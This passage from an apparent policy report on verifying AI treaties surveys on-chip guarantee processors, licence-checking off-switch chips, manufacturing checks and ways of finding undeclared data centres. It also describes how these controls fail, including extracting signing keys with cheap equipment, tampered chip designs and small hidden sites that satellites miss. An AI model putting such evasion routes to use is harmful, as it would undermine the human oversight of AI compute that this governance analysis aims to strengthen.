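Other proposals put the monitoring inside the AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding to each chip a "guarantee processor" that would produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that work only with a valid licence. Each chip contains many copies of a small circuit that checks the licence's digital signature, and a fresh random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence.

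Hardware of this kind could block forbidden work before it happens, whereas the gateway only helps an inspector discover it later. But both sides would have to trust the same chip. The host would own the chips and have plenty of time to attack them. The researchers who broke protected execution in 2025 extracted signing keys from processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. Many copies of a licence circuit make physical attacks harder but do not help if the manufacturer tampered with the shared design. A country whose chips needed foreign licences would also have to trust the issuer not to withhold them in a crisis.

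*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the possible checks on chip manufacture, from design to production, and found that no single one is sufficient. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties as inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to avoid jointly trusted processors altogether. For commercial AI services, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists an alternative to protected execution in which several providers repeat the same calculation and resolve any disagreement. This method works if at least one provider is honest.

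### Computers that nobody has declared

Neither the gateway nor a special chip reveals anything about a data centre that the inspectors don't know exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as forbidden work needs fewer chips, finding hidden computers is the first part of an AI treaty to fail. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings.

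The research group Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and a few million have no known owner.

Even a small hidden site could matter, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that monitoring how people use such models would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant groups of chips. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips sold before the treaty began. The number of those older chips grows every year that states delay the treaty.
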